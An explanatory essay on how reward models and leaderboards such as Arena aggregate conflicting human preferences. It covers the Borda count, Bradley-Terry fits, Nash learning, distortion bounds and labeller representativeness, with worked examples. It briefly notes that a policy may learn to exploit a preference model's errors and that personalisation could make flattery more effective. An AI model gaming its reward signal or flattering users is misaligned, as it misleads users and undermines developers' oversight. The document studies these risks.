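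## Whose preferences does the final score represent?

A reward model or a leaderboard gives each item one score, even when the people judging want different things. Some rule has to settle their disagreements, and developers usually pick that rule without discussion when they choose a loss function.

### How a majority's favourite can lose

Suppose 51% of people rank three answers in the order A, B, C, and 49% rank them B, C, A. Each table cell gives the share of people who prefer the row's answer to the column's.

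| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Total wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 51% | 51% | 1.02 |
| B | 49% | – | 100% | 1.49 |
| C | 49% | 0% | – | 0.49 |

A wins a majority of votes against both B and C, but B wins the most votes in total. With equal numbers of votes on each pair, the Bradley-Terry fit scores B 0.71 above A and A 0.80 above C. It predicts that B will win 67% of votes against A, but the true figure is 49%.

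Training then magnifies the gap. With a KL penalty weight of 0.1, B's lead of 0.71 multiplies the best policy's odds of writing B instead of A by about 1,200, so A, most people's favourite answer, would almost disappear.

The result depends on C, which is nobody's first choice. Without C, A beats B by 51 to 49. C has little effect if labellers rarely compare it with B. With 10,000 votes each on A against B and A against C, B overtakes A once labellers have compared B with C more than about 208 times.

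Both groups rank C directly below B, so C could be a slightly worse paraphrase of B. Language models produce many such near copies. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes a remedy that gives each answer less weight in the fit when others closely resemble it. Its guarantee assumes that people split about evenly between nearly identical answers. The guarantee wouldn't apply here because everyone prefers B to C, and B would still come first even with this reweighting.

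### The Borda count

The Borda count, which Jean-Charles de Borda proposed for elections in the 18th century, ranks options by their total wins. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that reward learning follows this rule when people's judgements depend on something the reward model isn't given, which they call hidden context. This could be the labeller's identity, instructions or mood.

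The proof starts from the fact that each answer's total wins predicted by the Bradley-Terry fit equal its actual total. An answer with a higher score has a better predicted chance against every opponent, so it also has more predicted wins in total. The scores therefore rank the answers in the same order as their total wins. Halpern and colleagues trace the underlying equation back to Zermelo's chess paper. The result requires that all pairs appear equally often and that the reward model can give each answer any score.

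Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of US aid for low-income students. Suppose, using invented numbers, that including this information makes the answer 1 point worse for 80% of users, because it wastes their time, and 20 points better for the other 20%. Including it raises the average by 3.2 points, but 80% of users would vote against it, so training on their votes would teach the chatbot to leave it out.

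The Borda order matches the order of average value when people's differences act like random noise with the same spread for every answer. The two orders can differ when some answers divide people more than others. The researchers also proved that no method using only comparisons can always recover the order of average value, because a vote doesn't show how strongly the voter prefers one answer to the other.

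The Borda count also rewards dishonesty. If the 51% in the first example pretended to rank C above B, B's total would fall from 1.49 to 0.98, and A would win with 1.02. A group of labellers who understood the training method could do the same.

### Learning a distribution of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed that reward models predict a range of scores for each answer, to show where people are likely to disagree. In one version, the reward model gives each answer a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. The predicted chance that A beats B is then

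P(A beats B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

Φ converts its input into a probability using a bell curve. If A's mean is 1 higher than B's and both standard deviations are 1, A should win 76% of the time. If people disagree more about A, so that its standard deviation is 3, its chance drops to 62%. A second version assigns a probability to each of several fixed scores.

The researchers tested both versions on Anthropic's early comparisons. Labellers had judged half of these for helpfulness and half for harmlessness, and the reward model wasn't told which was which. They measured how much of the variation in scores came from the answers rather than hidden context. For the first version, this share was 89% on the helpfulness data and 77% on the harmlessness data, but only 53% on the two combined. This lower share showed that the method had detected the different standards behind the combined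 labels.

They then tested the reward models on jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer higher for 25% of these prompts. With the two new models, ranking answers by mean score gave rates of 31% and 32%. Ranking them by a pessimistic score, the bottom 1% of each distribution, lowered the rates to 20% and 13%. Accuracy at judging helpfulness fell by 2 percentage points for the first version and didn't change for the second.

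This is promising, but the hidden difference was between two sets of instructions, which is probably easier to detect than differences between people who follow the same instructions. The pessimistic ranking is also a choice about whose preferences count. It gives people who strongly dislike an answer something close to a veto, which makes sense for an answer that explains how to build a weapon but less sense for a joke that some people hate.

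### Two tests from voting theory

Social choice theory, the study of how groups turn individual preferences into decisions, judges voting rules by axioms, or properties that a fair rule should have. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, applied two of them to reward learning:

- Pareto optimality: if everyone prefers one answer to another, it should get the higher score.
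- Pairwise majority consistency: if some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, and the reward model is able to produce it, the scores should follow that ranking.

The first example violates the second axiom, because majorities support the order A, B, C but the fit gives B, A, C. It satisfies the first axiom, because everyone prefers B to C and B scores higher. The first axiom always holds if a reward model can score each answer freely.

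A real reward model can't do that, because the same network has to score every answer. Ge and colleagues studied a simple version in which the score is a weighted sum of an answer's features. They proved that the Bradley-Terry loss and a wide range of similar losses can then break both axioms. For example, suppose everyone prefers answer P to answer Q because P is slightly more accurate, though slightly less detailed. If most of the other votes are disputes about detail, the fitted weights may mainly reflect those disputes and give accuracy too little weight, so that Q scores higher.

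Ge and colleagues designed a rule that satisfies both axioms. It builds on the Copeland rule, which ranks options by how many majority contests they win. According to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), Hollender and Kraiczy later found a less drastic way to enforce both axioms, which is to give some comparisons more weight in the Bradley-Terry loss.

These theorems show that failures are possible, but not how common they are. Failing Pareto optimality is more serious than breaking the majority axiom, because a score that everyone disagrees with is hard to defend. But that failure requires a carefully constructed set of answers, and large reward models can adjust their features during training. The majority axiom is easy to break, as the three-answer example shows, but people can reasonably disagree about whether breaking it is a fault.

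### Cycles and Nash learning

Sometimes there is no majority ranking. Suppose 40% of people rank three answers A, B, C, another 35% rank them B, C, A, and the remaining 25% rank them C, A, B. Then 65% prefer A to B, 75% prefer B to C, and 60% prefer C to A. Each person's preferences are consistent, but the group's form a cycle. The Borda count picks B, with a total of 1.10 against 1.05 for A and 0.85 for C, even though 65% of people prefer A to B.

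Nash learning from human feedback looks for a policy whose answers people prefer at least half the time on average, whichever other policy they are compared with. It does this without giving each answer a score. In the example, that policy writes A 50% of the time, B 20% and C 30%. A rival that always writes A wins 50% of the time overall, because it ties with A, beats B 65% of the time and beats C 40% of the time, counting a tie as half a win. A rival that always writes B or always writes C also gets 50%.

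The name comes from game theory. The calculation treats training as a game between two policies, and the result is a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy. Voting theorists call the same solution a maximal lottery. When there are only a few answers, a standard optimisation program can find it exactly. Halpern and colleagues explain that, for a language model, developers approximate it through self-play, training the policy against earlier versions of itself. Developers also add a KL penalty, as in ordinary RLHF.

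Nash learning takes more computation. A reward model can score ten answers one at a time, but a model that predicts which of two answers people prefer may have to judge up to 45 pairs. Its predictions can also be wrong, and a policy may learn to exploit those errors, as it would with a reward model. When people's preferences form a cycle, users who ask the same question can get different answers by chance.

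Another drawback of Nash learning is how it treats minorities. If one answer wins every majority vote, Nash learning without a KL penalty always picks it. In the 51–49 example, it would write A every time and give 49% of people their last choice. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proposes giving each group influence on the policy in proportion to its size, which in this example would produce a more even mix of A and B.

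### How often cycles occur

Shared judgements make cycles much less likely. Most labellers, for example, would put a clear, correct explanation above a garbled one. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that if each labeller instead ranked the answers in a random order, the chance of a cycle would approach 100% as the number of answers grew.

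Evidence from real data is limited. *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons* (2018), which used data from elections, games and ratings of jokes, notes that large amounts of cyclic behaviour are rare in practice. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) found at least one cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects of the MMLU test, but the "voters" were measures such as accuracy, running time and output length. These measures disagree much more than people usually do, and the researchers searched many combinations to find at least one cycle.

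*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) built sets of 216 to 363 cyclic examples from ratings of chatbot answers. It switched the criterion between pairs, for instance comparing A with B on honesty and B with C on helpfulness. This shows that cycles can occur when labellers attend to different qualities in different pairs, but not how often they occur. Measuring this properly would require many people to compare the same three or more answers, and many public datasets have only two answers per prompt.

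Cycles alone are therefore a weak reason to give up reward models. The conflict between total wins and majority votes is a stronger reason, because it can arise without a cycle.

### How much average welfare a method can lose

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how much harm pooling different people's votes can do. It assumes that each answer is worth between 0 and 1 to each person, and that each person votes according to a personal Bradley-Terry model. The chance of choosing X over Y is sigmoid(β × (value of X − value of Y)), so a higher β means votes follow a person's values more reliably. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average value to the average value the method delivers. A distortion of 2 means the method could deliver as little as half of the best achievable average value.

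Some loss is unavoidable. Suppose β is 5, and 11% of people value answer A at 1 and every other answer at 0. The other 89% value A at 0 and every other answer at 0.05. The first group almost always votes for A, while the second votes against it only slightly more often than not. Votes between A and any other answer therefore split almost exactly 50–50, and A looks no better than the rest. But A's average value is 0.11, about 2.5 times the others' 0.044. The sigmoid flattens for large differences, so a preference 20 times as strong moves a person's expected vote only about 8 times as far from 50–50.

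Gölz and colleagues proved that if each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

Nash learning reaches this limit exactly. The Borda count, and therefore RLHF without a KL penalty, has a distortion of at most the square of this limit. Its exact distortion isn't known, but for large β it is at least about β, which is about twice Nash learning's.

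| β | Chance of choosing an answer worth 0.2 more | Distortion of Nash learning | Upper limit for the Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60% | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 73% | 2.5 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 88% | 5.0 | 25.0 |

RLHF does much worse when the policy has to stay near a reference model. Its distortion can then grow exponentially with β, and it has no limit if certain answers tend to appear together in the comparisons. Nash learning keeps the same guarantee in both cases. RLHF fails because the fitted scores may be accurate for the answers that labellers compared most often but wrong for the ones the policy can write. If labellers mostly compared answers with C, but the reference model almost never writes C, the policy has to choose between A and B using scores that barely reflect how people compare them.

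The exponential result relies on a large mismatch between the training comparisons and the reference model's own answers. Developers can reduce the mismatch by collecting comparisons on those answers, as they already do when they repeat the training loop. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues including Haghtalab, reanalysed RLHF with limits on the size of the rewards. Its subtitle describes RLHF as "a decent utilitarian aligner", a much more favourable assessment than the 2025 paper's.

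Gölz and colleagues apply their results to Arena too, because its ranking comes from the same kind of fit. In the worst case, the top model could be about β times less useful on average than another model on the list. They warn that the gap could be even larger because Arena shows new and highly ranked models more often. Arena gives less weight to votes from common match-ups, which should reduce the effect of this uneven sampling. The weighting doesn't address the original gap, because even perfectly balanced votes don't show how much each voter cares.

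### The case for simple pooling

The Borda count uses information that majority rules discard. In the 51–49 example, it gives much more weight to B's unanimous win over C than to A's narrow win over B. It therefore selects B, which everyone ranks first or second, whereas almost half the people rank A last.

B is also likely to be better on average. If everyone's first choice is worth 1 and their last choice 0, A's average value is 0.51. B's is higher as long as the first group values it at more than about 0.04, which seems likely for any reasonable second choice. The usual objection is that this rule favours bland answers over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate. That may be a real loss for poetry, but for medical advice or a summary of a political dispute, broad acceptability is close to what most developers want.

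The choice of rule matters less when people mostly agree. If the group that ranks A first grew from 51% to more than two thirds, A would also win under the Borda count. On questions with a correct answer, most disagreement probably comes from careless or uninformed labellers, and pooling their votes helps cancel out their errors.

Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) offer another defence in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*. Developers usually pay only one labeller to judge each pair, since a second would double the cost. The recorded vote on every pair is then 100% to 0%, so the Borda count gives every win the same weight. If one answer beats all the others in the collected labels, the fit puts it first.

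This is true of the labels but is weak evidence about the population, because each "majority" is one person. If a different random person judged each pair in the 51–49 example, B would come first 49% of the time and A 26%, and the three labels would form a cycle the other 25% of the time. A reward model also partly averages out conflicting votes on similar pairs, which probably moves its scores back towards the Borda count.

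Xiao and colleagues also suggest that developers with several labels per pair take the majority vote before fitting. This turns the Borda count into the Copeland rule and makes A the winner. Halpern and colleagues note that many developers already do this, usually because they regard the minority votes as noise. The choice matters more than it seems to, because majority voting treats a 51% majority the same as a unanimous one.

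### How far individual users differ from the pooled ranking

A pooled ranking could summarize a group fairly and still be a poor guide for most of its members. Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) tested this in *Personalized Benchmarking*, using a public set of Chatbot Arena votes from 13,383 users. They ranked the models separately for each of the 115 users who had voted at least 25 times, then correlated each ranking with the pooled one. A correlation of 1 would mean the same order, and 0 would mean no relationship.

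With Elo ratings, the average correlation was 0.43, and about 70% of users had a correlation below 0.5. With Bradley-Terry scores, the average was 0.04, and 57% of users had a correlation below 0.1. The researchers conclude that pooled rankings do not reflect most people's preferences.

Each user cast too few votes to support such a strong conclusion. These users entered an average of 59 prompts each, so if they compared 20 models, each model came up about six times per user. With so few votes, users' rankings would differ by chance even if everyone had exactly the same preferences. For example, if the models' true win rates typically differ from the average by 15 percentage points, the win rates observed for one user would have a correlation of only about 0.6 with the true ones.

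The gap between the two methods also points to noise, because both used the same votes and a real difference in taste should appear in both. Elo's small updates limit how far one odd result can shift a model's score. A Bradley-Terry fit has no such limit, so a model that won its only two contests can get an extremely high score. The Elo score is therefore probably more meaningful.

Some of the remaining difference may come from what people asked rather than what they like. A programmer and a novelist could judge every answer the same way and still rank the models differently, because each saw the models do different work. The researchers did find large differences in users' topics and writing styles. To separate taste from chance, they could have split each user's votes in half and compared the rankings from the two halves. If a user's two rankings correlated at only 0.4, a correlation of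 0.43 with the pooled ranking would not be unusual.

Personalised models are one response to real differences in taste. Halpern and colleagues describe methods that learn a few common reward components and estimate each user's mix of them from a handful of votes. They warn that personalisation can reinforce people's existing views. It could also make flattery more effective, as with training on thumbs feedback.

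### Who votes and who labels

No rule for pooling judgements can represent people who never gave any. InstructGPT learned from about 40 contractors, and HelpSteer2's labellers were all in the United States. InstructGPT's reward model worked well for labellers whose judgements it wasn't trained on, but that shows only that the contractors were similar to one another. They may still have differed from ChatGPT's users around the world.

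Arena draws on a much larger group, but its visitors choose to take part, and a few are far more active than the rest. The 115 frequent voters in Gârbacea and colleagues' data were less than 1% of users. Arena's voters also write their own prompts, so they decide what the models are tested on as well as which answers win.

Recruiting a representative sample would help, but it wouldn't solve the Pell Grant problem. Low-income students would still be a minority, and their votes would count no more than those of people who barely care. Developers would need to ask raters how much the answer matters to them, or give more weight to the votes of the people it affects most.

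Developers could also learn more from the labellers they already have. If each person judges only one pair and the votes split evenly, nobody can tell whether everyone is indifferent or two groups strongly disagree. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per person can be enough to identify different types of voter, under certain assumptions about how preferences are structured. Developers would need to record which labeller made each judgement, even if only by an anonymous number, instead of combining all the votes before training.
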